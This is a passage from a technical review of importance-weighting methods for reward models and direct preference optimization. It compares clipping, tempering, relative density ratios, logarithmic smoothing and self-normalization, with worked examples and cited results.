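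Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, make the same choice in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. They test whether a controller trained in simulation is safe to deploy, using only runs of the controller already in operation. Each run's weight is a product of per-step ratios. They cap the running product instead of each ratio, so that ratios above and below 1 can cancel before the cap takes effect. (A later section covers the same question for tokens in language models.) They prove that the resulting bias is at most the maximum cost per step times the discounted sum of the lost mass at each step.

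When costs are never negative, clipping large weights can only lower the estimated cost, so a dangerous controller may look safe. Clipping the weights in a reward-model loss likewise understates the loss on the target policy's responses. A low clipped loss is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has become accurate on those responses.

### When the ratio itself has to be learned

Preference datasets of unknown origin have no data-policy probabilities, so a developer who wants weights must estimate the ratio from samples. Wang and Goel study this problem for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. Their starting point is least-squares importance fitting. It takes one sample from the data distribution and one from the target distribution, and fits a function ŵ by minimizing

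½ × (average of ŵ² over the data sample) − (average of ŵ over the target sample).

The minimizer is the true ratio with unlimited samples, but when samples are limited, some regions may contain many target examples and few or no data examples. Raising ŵ in those regions lowers the objective almost without penalty, so the fit overestimates the ratio there.

Weights are usually fitted first and clipped afterwards, which limits the final weights but does not prevent the same overfitting during fitting. Wang and Goel instead fit min(ŵ, B) from the start, so raising ŵ above the cap B does not improve the objective. They prove that the fitted weights come close to the true ratio clipped at B, and that the sample size needed does not depend on how large the unclipped ratio can be. However, the required number of data examples includes a term in B⁴, so doubling the cap multiplies that term by 16.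 The clipped fit is also harder to compute, because the optimization problem is no longer convex even for models linear in their features.

In conformal prediction, practitioners can simply estimate the mass lost by clipping or dropping weights, then compensate by aiming for a slightly higher probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. Reward models have no equivalent correction, because knowing how much of the target distribution is missing doesn't show which responses the model now scores too high or too low.

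*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applies clipped estimated weights to a reward model for advertising at Meta. Several ranking models, auctions and business rules jointly decide which advertisement a user sees, so nobody knows the probability with which the system chose it. The reward model predicts clicks and is used to estimate, before launch, how well several candidate ranking policies would do.

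One method estimates the weights by having each candidate policy choose advertisements for past users and training a classifier to tell which policy made a given choice. If the classifier sees equally many examples from each policy, the ratio for a candidate is the classifier's probability for that candidate divided by its probability for the existing system. The weight is the average of these ratios over the candidates. It becomes very large when the classifier gives a probability near zero that the existing system chose the advertisement. After the classifier is fitted, the method clips the estimated weight at c, multiplies the training loss by it, and monitors the effective sample size of the clipped weights.

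The weighted reward model chose among candidate policies better than an unweighted one, both in a simulator and on production traffic. In the simulator, the gains were largest where the candidates overlapped least with the existing system. This is direct evidence about reward models, though for clicks rather than text. The comparison was between clipped weights and no weights, so the results don't establish which cap is best. Malmir and colleagues concede that weights cannot help with advertisements that the existing system almost never shows. They estimate how much of each candidate's traffic falls in that region and send the candidate to a live test if the share is too high. A developer of language models could similarly collect new preference labels when the lost mass is large.

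### A sweep over caps in direct preference optimization

For text, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, varied the cap on a pair's weight. Their experiments concern DPO, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to an implicit reward:

r(s, a) = β log[ πθ(a|s) / πref(a|s) ],

where πθ is the policy in training and πref is the supervised model it starts from. As πθ moves away from πref, the labelled pairs resemble its own responses less and less. Nguyen and colleagues therefore multiply the loss of each pair by the same pair weight as for reward models, clipped at a cap, with πref as the data policy and πθ, the policy being trained, as the target policy.

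The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. A gold reward model based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B labelled the training pairs and later evaluated the results. Training made two passes over the data with β at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. At β = 0.01, the weakest constraint tested, several other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted method did not decline, and its policy stayed much closer to the supervised model.

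The best cap in the sweep was c of about 2.7 (log c = 1.0). With this cap, the gold reward model scored the trained policy's summaries above the dataset's preferred summaries about 92% of the time over three random seeds. This cap also allowed the largest divergence from the supervised model. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the sweep as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which a higher cap permits larger updates and comes closer to the intended loss, but a few pairs dominate if the cap is too high.

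In a separate test on dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's responses to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the weighted method had a win rate of 6.33% and DPO 5.81%. χ-PO, which penalizes departures from the supervised model more strongly, reached 6.85%.

The paper's formula for the clipped weight appears to contain a misprint. It takes the maximum of the weight and ε, which would make ε a floor, but the abstract describes clipping the ratio to a maximum value. The reported results fit a cap better. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training and that fewer and fewer pairs influenced the updates. With a floor at 2.7, every pair's weight would stay at or above 2.7, so pairs would not lose influence in this way. To cap the weights, the formula would need a minimum in place of the maximum.

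The best cap for DPO may be a poor guide to the best cap for a reward model, because DPO weights change during training. At the start, πθ equals πref, so every weight is 1 and a cap of 2.7 has no effect. Later, the policy moves probability to responses outside the dataset, and the weights of many labelled pairs shrink towards zero. Those pairs then contribute little to the updates, so training slows down on its own. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping, and report that at low β the policy settled where the square root of its KL divergence was about 5.5. The weights don't slow a reward model's training in this way, because its developer computes them once from two existing policies and they stay fixed throughout training.

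If the square root of the divergence is 5.5, the divergence is about 30 per response. Under the log-normal formula, practically all of the policy's probability would then lie on pairs with weights above 2.7. The weights were introduced to estimate the loss on the policy's own responses, and the clipped loss would be a very poor estimate of it. The good results at this cap probably come more from the braking effect than from correcting accurately for the change of policy.

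Importance weights that depend on the trained parameters also cause a problem if the gradient passes through them. Training can then reduce the loss by making labelled pairs unlikely instead of ranking them correctly, and in the extreme case, all the weights and the loss go to zero. Treating the weight as a constant in each update prevents this. In the main theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, the weight is outside the gradient in this way. A reward model does not have this problem because the importance weights in its loss do not depend on its parameters.

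### Propensity floors in classification losses

Reward models trained on user feedback need a different kind of weight. Most users never click "like" or "dislike", and some kinds of response draw more reactions than others. The propensity q is the chance that a user gives feedback on a particular response. A kind of response with q = 0.1 appears in the labelled data a tenth as often as it would if every response got feedback, and weighting each of its labels by 1/q = 10 corrects for this. Up to a constant, 1/q is an importance weight that takes the distribution of all responses as its target and the distribution of responses with feedback as its data distribution.

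Small propensities produce huge weights, so practitioners often impose a floor. Flooring the propensity is the same as clipping the weight:

1 / max(q, q_min) = min(1/q, 1/q_min).

A floor of 0.05 on q caps the weight 1/q at 20. A kind of response with q = 0.01 then gets a weight of 20 instead of 100, so it has a fifth of its proper influence. The underweighting always affects the responses that users rarely react to.

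The damage is worse if the propensity depends on the label. Suppose users react to 10% of the responses they like and 1% of those they dislike. The exact weights are then 10 for good labels and 100 for bad ones. Flooring the propensity at 0.05 leaves the good labels at 10 but cuts the bad ones to 20, a fifth of their proper weight. This raises the learned score by log 5, about 1.6, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. If reaction rates differ between kinds of response, the shift also differs, and the floor can change how responses rank.

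Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, avoid large weights altogether. They consider feedback such as copying a response, which happens only if the user likes the response and also acts on it. An uncopied response may be bad, or it may be good without the user having needed a copy. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the chance y that a response is good and another to estimate the chance t that the user acts. A copied response counts as good. An uncopied one counts as good with weight

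y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

and as bad with the remaining weight. With y = 0.6 and t = 0.5, these weights are 0.43 and 0.57. They always add up to 1, so no response can dominate the loss and the method needs no cap. It has no propensity floor either, only a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. The sensitivity tests vary the learning rate, the batch size and the share of good responses that draw feedback, but not ε.

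The experiments used three datasets with known labels and simulated which labels users would reveal. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. Doubly robust methods predict the error for every response and use inverse propensities only to correct that prediction.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied responses count as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
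| Inverse propensity | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Stabilized doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain inverse-propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and about the same on UltraFeedback. Noisy weights could explain this, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to these methods still counting every uncopied response as bad. Their explanation is supported by the performance of SelectMix, which treats the wrong labels as noise, uses no propensities, and beat every inverse-propensity variant on all three datasets.

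The simulation is also a mild test of extreme weights. The chance of feedback depended only on whether a response was good, not on its topic or style, so all good responses had the same true propensity. Very large weights could arise only from errors in estimating it. The comparison therefore does not show whether a floor would have made inverse-propensity weighting work.

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but data on copying determine only the product of y and t. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of response, they may like 30% and copy all of those, or like 60% and copy half. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and the loss does not favour the correct one.

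## Tempering weights and mixing the denominator

Clipping changes only the weights above the cap. Tempering raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1, so the loss becomes

L_η(θ) = −E[ w^η log σ( r(s, a_w) − r(s, a_l) ) ].

Setting η = 1 gives exact weighting and η = 0 gives unweighted training. Values in between move weights toward 1. At η = 0.5, a weight of 10,000 becomes 100 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1. Tempering passes the swapping test, so, like clipping, it changes only the mix of pairs the loss averages over.

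### The policy that tempered weights aim at

The data policy writes a response a with probability π1(a|s). Multiplying this by the tempered ratio gives

π1(a|s) × [πi(a|s) / π1(a|s)]^η = π1(a|s)^(1−η) πi(a|s)^η.

These products do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z_η(s), gives a policy π_η that lies between the data policy and the target policy. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, call it a geometric bridge. They work on policy-gradient training, but the identity holds for any loss: apart from the factor Z_η(s), a tempered weight is the exact importance weight for π_η. A pair contains two responses and so picks up the factor twice:

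L_η(θ) = Σ P(s) Z_η(s)² × (average loss over pairs that π_η would write for s), summed over prompts s.

Tempering a pair's weight is the same as tempering each response's ratio and multiplying the results. The weighted pairs for a prompt therefore look like two independent draws from one policy. This is not true when a cap applies to the product of the ratios.

In the earlier example with three response lengths, exact weights gave a slope of −0.78 and the unweighted fit gave +0.78. An exponent of 0.5 turns the weights of 1/9 and 9 into 1/3 and 3, and the fitted slope is 0. At η = 0.1 the slope is +0.68, so most of the correction is lost.

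### Prompts where the policy has moved most count less

The factor Z_η(s) is closely related to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the divergence of order η as

D_η(πi ‖ π1) = [1 / (η − 1)] × log Σ πi(a|s)^η π1(a|s)^(1−η).

The sum inside the logarithm is Z_η(s), so

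Z_η(s) = exp( −(1 − η) D_η(πi ‖ π1) ).

The divergence is never negative, so Z_η(s) is at most 1. For η strictly between 0 and 1, Z_η(s) equals 1 only if the two policies agree completely on prompt s. The further the policy has moved on a prompt, the less that prompt counts in the loss.

If log-weights are normally distributed and the log-weight of a pair has variance v, the factor Z_η(s)² equals exp(−η(1 − η)v/2). Exact weights would count a prompt on which the policy has barely moved, with v = 1, the same as a prompt with v = 20. At η = 0.5 the factors are 0.88 and 0.08, so the first prompt counts about eleven times as much as the second. At η = 0.1 it counts 2.4 times as much, and at η = 0.001 the difference is about 1%. The effect disappears at η = 0 and η = 1 because constant weights and exact weights both average 1 on every prompt.

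This side effect works against the purpose of retraining, since an old reward model is most likely to be out of date on the prompts where the policy has changed most. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues avoid it by rescaling the weights within each prompt, across the eight responses they have for it. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, but a developer could still estimate Z_η(s) by sampling extra responses from the data policy and averaging their tempered ratios. This requires more computation but no new labels.

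### The exponent as a stronger KL penalty

A policy that has fully converged on a reward r under a KL penalty with coefficient β is proportional to π1 exp(r/β). Substituting this into the formula for the bridge gives

π_η ∝ π1^(1−η) × [π1 exp(r/β)]^η = π1 exp(ηr/β).

This is the policy that the same reward would have produced under a penalty of β/η. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for a different purpose, which is to try out several penalties without retraining. Its method mixes the predictions of an unaligned and an aligned model one token at a time during generation, which only approximates the bridge over whole responses. The paper still reports that the mixed model behaves very similarly to models retrained with the corresponding penalty, which suggests that the reading is useful even though real policies do not converge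 fully.

An exponent of 0.5 thus trains the reward model for a policy with twice the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 in all their language-model experiments and β = 0.05 in most of them, which gives a penalty of 50. If the old reward model scores one response 5 points above another, a penalty of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^100, while a penalty of 50 multiplies them by about 1.1. With a penalty of 50, the reward model is therefore trained for a policy almost identical to the data policy.

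Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the reference policy in the penalty after each round, so their third policy reflects two reward models in succession. If training fully converges, that policy is proportional to π1 exp((r1 + r2)/β), and tempering with η = 0.001 again divides the exponent by 1,000. At this η, a pair needs a log-weight of 693 before tempering to count twice as much as a pair with a weight of 1.

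### How much variance tempering removes

In the log-normal illustration with 106 tokens per pair, tempering raises the effective fraction of the data from exp(−9.54) to exp(−9.54η²). The table also gives the bridge's per-pair KL divergence from each of the two policies.

| η | Effective fraction | Effective number out of 278,496 | Divergence from data policy | Divergence from target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
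| 1 | 0.007% | 20 | 4.77 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 1,300 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 26,000 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 153,000 | 0.30 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 253,000 | 0.05 | 3.86 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 278,000 | 0.0005 | 4.68 |

Because η enters as a square, the noise falls quickly at first. Lowering η from 1 to 0.75 raises the effective number from 20 to 1,300, while the bridge stays close to the target policy. Below 0.1 there is almost no noise left to remove, and a smaller exponent only discards more of the correction. Longer responses need a smaller exponent for the same effective fraction. (An exponent of 1/T, for T tokens, gives the length-normalized weight, which a later section covers.)

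The bridge is also an optimal compromise between πi and π1 in the sense that it minimizes η times the KL divergence from πi plus (1 − η) times the KL divergence from π1. This follows from a result of van Erven and Harremoës.

Whether clipping or tempering stays closer to the target depends on how strongly they alter the weights. If the policy in the illustration has moved equally on all prompts, the clipped distribution shares 80% of its probability with the target at an effective number of 1,500, and the tempered one shares 69%. At an effective number of 16,000, tempering is slightly closer, with 48% compared with 46% for clipping.

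### Relative weights

With p0 and p1 as before for the probabilities of a pair under the data and target policies, and α for the share of the data distribution in the mixed denominator, the relative weight is

w_α = p1 / (α p0 + (1 − α) p1) = w / (α + (1 − α) w).

The weight w_α stays below 1/(1 − α) however large w becomes. At α = 0.9, that bound is 10. Setting α = 1 restores the exact weight, and α = 0 makes every weight 1.

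Papers differ on which distribution α multiplies. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) introduced the relative ratio in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*. They put α on the distribution in the numerator, which here is the target, so their bound is 1/α. *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses the same convention. Ackermann and colleagues put α on the data distribution, as in the formula above, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in Yamada's notation. A developer who copied 0.9 into code written for Yamada's convention would cap the weights at 1.11 instead of 10, and the correction could barely raise any pair's weight above 1.

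Relative weights act as a smooth cap. A hard cap of 10 leaves a weight of 9 alone and cuts a weight of 11 to 10. The relative weight with the same bound already reduces a weight of 9 to 5 and approaches 10 only slowly:

| Exact weight | Hard cap of 10 | Relative, α = 0.9 | Tempered, η = 0.5 | Relative, then tempered, α = 0.9, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.9955 |
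| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.0017 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 10 | 1.0022 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 100 | 1.0023 |

The relative weight is an exact importance weight for data drawn from the mixture, but the labelled pairs come from p0 alone. Multiplying p0 by w_α gives 1 / (α/p1 + (1 − α)/p0), a weighted harmonic mean of the two probabilities, whereas tempering gives a weighted geometric mean. The average relative weight on a prompt is also at most 1 and falls as the policies diverge, so relative weights also reduce the influence of prompts on which the policy has changed.

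In the log-normal illustration, the smooth cap with α = 0.9 gives an effective number of about 20,000, compared with 16,000 for the hard cap of 10. Both distributions share just under half of their probability with the target. The smooth cap therefore has little advantage over the hard cap when the weights are known, and its smoothness does not help the optimizer, because the weights are fixed.

Its main advantage appears when a developer has to estimate the ratio from samples, where ordinary least-squares fitting can badly overestimate it. The method of Yamada and colleagues fits the relative ratio directly and minimizes, in the notation used here,

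(α/2) × (average of ŵ² over the data sample) + ((1 − α)/2) × (average of ŵ² over the target sample) − (average of ŵ over the target sample).

The middle term penalizes large values on the target examples. In a region with no data examples, the best value is 1/(1 − α), so the fit stays finite. With the kernel model of Yamada and colleagues, the solution can be found by solving a system of linear equations, whereas the clipped fit of Wang and Goel is not convex. Yamada and colleagues also prove that the leading error in estimating a divergence between the distributions grows with the ratio's largest value, which the mixture limits.

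*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models, though not to a separate reward model. As the sample size grows, its error bound shrinks at the same rate as the bound for the ordinary ratio, but its constants are much smaller. The bound for the ordinary ratio contains the inverse of the smallest probability of any preferred response, which is extremely large for text.

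### Stacking the devices

Ackermann and colleagues raised the relative weight with α = 0.9 to the power 0.001, as shown in the last column of the table above. The stacked weight cannot exceed 10^0.001, or 1.0023, and even a pair with an exact weight of 0.01 keeps a weight of 0.9955. Tempering at this exponent removes almost all the variation, so the mixture has little further effect. Ackermann and colleagues call the combination redundant and saw no noticeable difference when they left the mixture out.

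The effect of a cap depends on whether clipping comes before or after tempering. Clipping at 10 and then tempering with η = 0.1 is equivalent to tempering first and clipping at 1.26. Tempering first and then clipping at 10 affects only pairs whose exact weight exceeds 10 billion. A paper that reports a cap and an exponent without their order does not fully specify the method.

In policy-gradient training on text that partly comes from an auxiliary model, *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) limits the log-ratio to the range from −M to M, multiplies it by a tempering exponent α, exponentiates, and caps the result at c_max. If exp(αM) is below c_max, the final cap never applies; otherwise, it makes the upper limit on the log-ratio unnecessary. The lower limit keeps the weight from falling below exp(−αM). The paper acknowledges that the resulting coefficient is not an unbiased importance ratio.

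### Exponential smoothing in off-policy learning

Most theory on raising importance weights to a power comes from outside reward modelling. Korba and Portier (2021), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling meets Mirror Descent*, studied how to sample from a complicated distribution in successive rounds. They showed that an exponent between 0 and 1 trades bias against variance, and they let the exponent change as the algorithm runs.

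Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to off-policy learning, which uses records of an old policy's decisions to find a better policy, in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*. They motivate it with an example in which clipping fails. There are 100 actions, and the old policy chooses action 50 with probability 0.95 and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other 99. Action 1 is the best, with an average reward of 0.1, while action 50 averages 0.051. A policy that always chooses action 1 has a weight of 1,980 whenever that action appears in the records. Capping the weight at 100 reduces the policy's estimated reward to about 0.005, which makes action 1 look worse than action 50.

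Tempering can lead to this mistake too. By the same arithmetic, an exponent of 0.9 lowers the estimate for action 1 to 0.047 and barely changes the one for action 50, so action 50 still has the higher estimate. Avoiding the mistake requires an exponent above about 0.91. Tempering does preserve the order of the weights, whereas a cap makes all weights above it equal. Clipping is also criticized because the objective becomes flat when all weights exceed the cap, but this criticism applies to policies in training, not to reward models.

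Aouali and colleagues define two smoothed versions of the importance weight π/π0, where π is the new policy and π0 is the old one. The tempered ratio, (π/π0)^β, applies a power to the whole weight, while π/π0^α applies it only to the denominator. Their main guarantee covers only the second form because the proof needs an estimator that is linear in π. The guarantee bounds the error in both directions, holds for all policies at once, and requires a limit on a second-moment term rather than on the largest weight.

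The two forms behave very differently on text. The weight π/π0^α equals the exact weight times π0^(1−α). If the data policy gives each token of a 53-token response a probability of about 0.37, the whole response has a probability of about e^−53. At α = 0.9, the extra factor is about 0.005 for this response and 0.07 for one half as long, so the power on the denominator favours short and predictable text. At α = 0, the weight is the new policy's probability, as in WPO. Implicit exploration, a related method that uses π/(π0 + γ), has the same problem because any ordinary value of γ is vastly larger than the probability of a whole response.

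### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, started from the guarantee instead of the estimator. They derived an upper bound on a policy's cost that holds for a whole class of altered weights, then looked for the alteration that makes the bound tightest. If the bound uses only second moments, the answer is a form of clipping. If it uses all moments, the result is a new estimator that replaces x, the weight times the size of the reward, by

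(1/λ) log(1 + λx).

Small values hardly change, and large ones grow only logarithmically. With λ = 0.1, a value of 10 becomes 6.9 and a value of 1,000 becomes 46, whereas a cap at 1/λ would give 10 for both. The estimator has no upper limit, but for rewards between 0 and 1 its variance over n records is at most 1/(λn). Its bias is at most λ times the second moment of x. If that moment is finite and λ is proportional to 1/√n, both the variance and the bias approach zero as n grows.

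On one dataset with 16,384 records, the new bound was within 3.5% of the true value, compared with 4.1% for the implicit exploration bound, 4.9% for the new clipping bound, and 13.8% for an older clipping bound. In 110 tests of choosing among four policies, selecting by the new bound never led to a policy worse than the old one, while selecting by unaltered estimates sometimes did.

The guarantee depends on the sign of the quantity being estimated. Smoothing lowers estimated rewards, so it gives a cautious estimate of a policy's performance. A reward-model loss is a positive quantity to be minimized, so smoothing understates it, as clipping does.

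Applying the formula directly to w times the Bradley-Terry loss would also bias the learned reward. If ℓ is the unweighted loss on the pair, the gradient gets an effective weight of w/(1 + λwℓ). This weight depends on the label, because ℓ is larger when the lower-scored response wins, which makes the weight smaller. Suppose annotators prefer one response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1, and λw = 1. The smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.03, which corresponds to a preference of 88%. More data would not correct this exaggeration. Smoothing only the weight, with (1/λ) log(1 + λw), avoids the bias because it keeps the weight the same whichever response wins.

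### Choosing the exponent

For each prompt, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues choose the largest exponent that keeps the effective sample size at or above a fraction κ of the number of responses. They prove that the effective sample size never rises as the exponent increases, so bisection finds this exponent quickly. If the exact weights already meet the target, the exponent stays at 1.

The experiments used κ = 0.85 on mathematical reasoning, with responses from policies up to 32 updates old. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 18.5%, compared with 16.2%. These results are for policy gradients rather than reward model losses. The comparison did not include a single fixed exponent, so it does not show how much the adaptive choice contributed. The system discarded unlikely tokens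 during sampling but computed ratios from the full distributions, so the weights were not exact importance weights for the bridge.

In the log-normal illustration, applying the rule to the whole dataset gives an exponent of 0.13 for κ = 0.85 and 0.27 for κ = 0.5. These exponents are equivalent to multiplying the original KL penalty β by about 7.7 and 3.7. The rule controls noise but sets no limit on bias. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues bound the bias separately, by the largest reward times the square root of the chi-squared divergence of the bridge from the target policy. For pairs in the illustration, that square root is 0.32 at η = 0.9 but 3.1 at η = 0.5, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

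Aouali and colleagues choose the exponent that minimizes an estimated bias plus √(2KV/n), where V is a second-moment term and K grows as the learned policy moves away from a starting distribution fixed in advance. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes an extension of this kind of bound to clipping and other alterations of the weights, so one can compare them on equal terms.

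The same trade-off can guide tempering for a reward model. Suppose the loss in the log-normal illustration lies between 0 and 1, and the bias is as large as the distance between the bridge and the target allows. For one fixed reward model and 95% confidence, K is about 3, the best exponent is about 0.85, and the total error could still reach 0.33. If searching over many possible reward models raises K to 1,000, the best exponent falls to about 0.43 and the possible error rises to 0.83. A flexible reward model therefore needs a smaller exponent than the spread of the weights alone would suggest, although when K is this large the bound is too loose to determine which exponent to use.

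## Self-normalizing over the dataset, the batch or the prompt

Clipping, tempering and relative weights all push the average weight below 1. Self-normalization fixes the average by dividing each weight by a sum taken over the dataset, a training batch or the responses to one prompt. Dividing by a sum over the dataset is nearly harmless, but dividing by a sum over a batch changes what the reward model learns.

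### The classical estimator

Let f be some quantity measured on each pair, such as the loss of a fixed reward model, and let μ be its average over the target policy's pairs. From n pairs written by the data policy, the plain estimate of μ is (1/n) Σ w_i f_i. The self-normalized estimate is

Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i.

Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so it works even when the weights are known only up to a constant factor. The estimate also stays between the smallest and largest observed f, and adding a constant to f adds the same constant to the estimate. The plain estimate has neither property. For example, if a reward model gives every response the same score, its loss is 0.69 on every pair. The self-normalized estimate is then exactly 0.69, while the plain estimate is 0.69 times the average weight. In the log-normal illustration, that average has a standard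 error of about 0.22 even with 278,496 pairs.

In large samples the self-normalized estimate has a variance of E[w²(f − μ)²]/n, a standard result that *Large Language Bayes* (2025) uses. The plain estimate has a variance of (E[w²f²] − μ²)/n. To see which is smaller, consider a family of estimates that subtract a baseline b from f before weighting and add it back afterwards:

b + (1/n) Σ w_i (f_i − b).

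Setting b = 0 gives the plain estimate. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that self-normalization is equivalent in large samples to setting b = μ, and that the variance is lowest at b* = Cov(w, wf)/Var(w). For a positive μ, self-normalization therefore has lower variance than the plain estimate whenever b* is more than half of μ, and setting b = b* gives a variance no higher than either. The proof assumes bounded weights and a large sample. They still consider self-normalization a stable default for very small samples, and a validation set with an effective size of 20 is that small.

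Self-normalizing biases the estimate, because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. *K-ABENA* (2026), which leaves some examples out of each training batch and reweights others to compensate, shows that the bias of a batch gradient is exactly minus the covariance between the estimate and the average weight in the sample. When a sample contains a very heavy pair, its estimate is close to that pair's value and its sum of weights is large, and dividing by that sum makes the sample count for less. *Analytical Correction for Subsampling Bias in Drifting Models* (2026) derives the leading term of the bias for image generators, −E[w²(f − μ)]/n, which pulls the estimate away from the most heavily weighted examples.

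This bias shrinks as 1/n and the random error as 1/√n, so in a large sample the bias is small compared with the random error, but in a tiny sample it is severe. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) points out that with n = 1 the weight cancels and the estimate is f_1, leaving no correction.

### When the weights contain the parameters being learned

Self-normalization became popular in off-policy learning, where the new policy is in the numerator of the weight and changes during training. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, showed that a learner can exploit these changing weights, a problem they called propensity overfitting.

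The example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The loss is −2 if the output matches the input and −1 otherwise, so no policy can do better than −2. The old system chose each output with probability 1/k. If no input repeats, a new policy that memorizes the logged output for each input has a weight of k on every record. With k = 100, its plain estimated loss is −100 or lower, so it looks far better than the best possible policy. Its self-normalized estimate is about −1.01, the average loss in the records, while the best policy gets an estimate of −2 if at least one record contains a match.

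Adding 2 to every loss, so that losses are 0 or 1, creates the opposite problem. A policy that gives every logged output zero probability has weights of zero, so its estimated loss is zero, the same as the best policy's. Importance-weighted DPO fails in the same way if the gradient passes through the weights.

Swaminathan and Joachims compared the two estimators on four classification datasets in which an example can have several labels. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example, over ten runs:

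| Estimator and sign of the losses | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, negative losses | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Plain, positive losses | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| Self-normalized, negative losses | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Self-normalized, positive losses | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |

The average weight should be close to 1. With the plain estimator, it ended between 1.2 and 5.4 when losses were negative and below 0.3 when they were positive, while with self-normalization it stayed between 0.82 and 0.98. The self-normalized method still capped the weights to keep the variance finite, and removing its variance penalty raised the error on TMC from 2.072 to 3.609.

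Reward models retrained for a new policy cannot overfit in this way, because their weights are fixed.

### Dividing by the sum over the dataset

With fixed weights, the self-normalized loss over the whole dataset is

L(θ) = −Σ w_i log σ( r(s_i, a_w,i) − r(s_i, a_l,i) ) / Σ w_i.

The denominator is the same for every θ, so dividing by it scales the loss and its gradient by a constant but does not move the minimum. A later section covers how this scaling affects optimizers.

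The constant matters if the loss includes another term that is not divided by it, such as a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large parameters. Dividing the weighted loss by an average weight w̄ has the same effect on the minimizer as multiplying λ by w̄. In the log-normal illustration, weights clipped at 10 average about 0.32. Without normalization, the labels therefore count about a third as much relative to the penalty as in unweighted training. Normalization removes this difference and also prevents a developer who compares several caps or exponents from accidentally changing the strength of regularization.

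Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, note that the self-normalized objective cannot be optimized directly on small batches because it does not split into a sum over samples. This problem arises because the denominator changes as the policy trains. For a reward model, one pass over the data before training gives the denominator, which every batch can then use.

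### Dividing by the sum over the batch

Many implementations normalize within each batch instead, since the batch is already available in the code. In a batch of four pairs with weights 100, 1, 1 and 1, the heavy pair gets 100/103, or 0.97, of the batch's update. Each pair in a batch of four with equal weights gets 0.25, so a weight of 100 has only about four times the influence of a weight of 1 in an even batch. The three light pairs get 0.01 each, about 1/26 of what they would get in an even batch, only because they share a batch with the heavy pair.

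With B pairs per batch, a pair of weight w among pairs of weight 1 has an influence of

B × w / (w + B − 1),

relative to a pair in an even batch. This can never exceed B, so the batch size acts as a hidden cap. The formula equals the relative weight w / (α + (1 − α)w), where α is the data distribution's share of the denominator, with α = 1 − 1/B. In a batch of 10, α is 0.9 (0.1 in Yamada's notation), and the influence cannot exceed 10.

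Real batches contain a variety of weights. Averaged over random batches, the update is the gradient of a weighted loss in which each pair has the altered weight

u = E[ B w / (w + S) ],

where S is the sum of the weights of the other B − 1 pairs. These altered weights average exactly 1, increase with w and stay below B. They do not depend on which response won, so they pass the swapping test. A correctly specified reward model would still converge to the true reward. A misspecified one converges to an answer that depends on the batch size.

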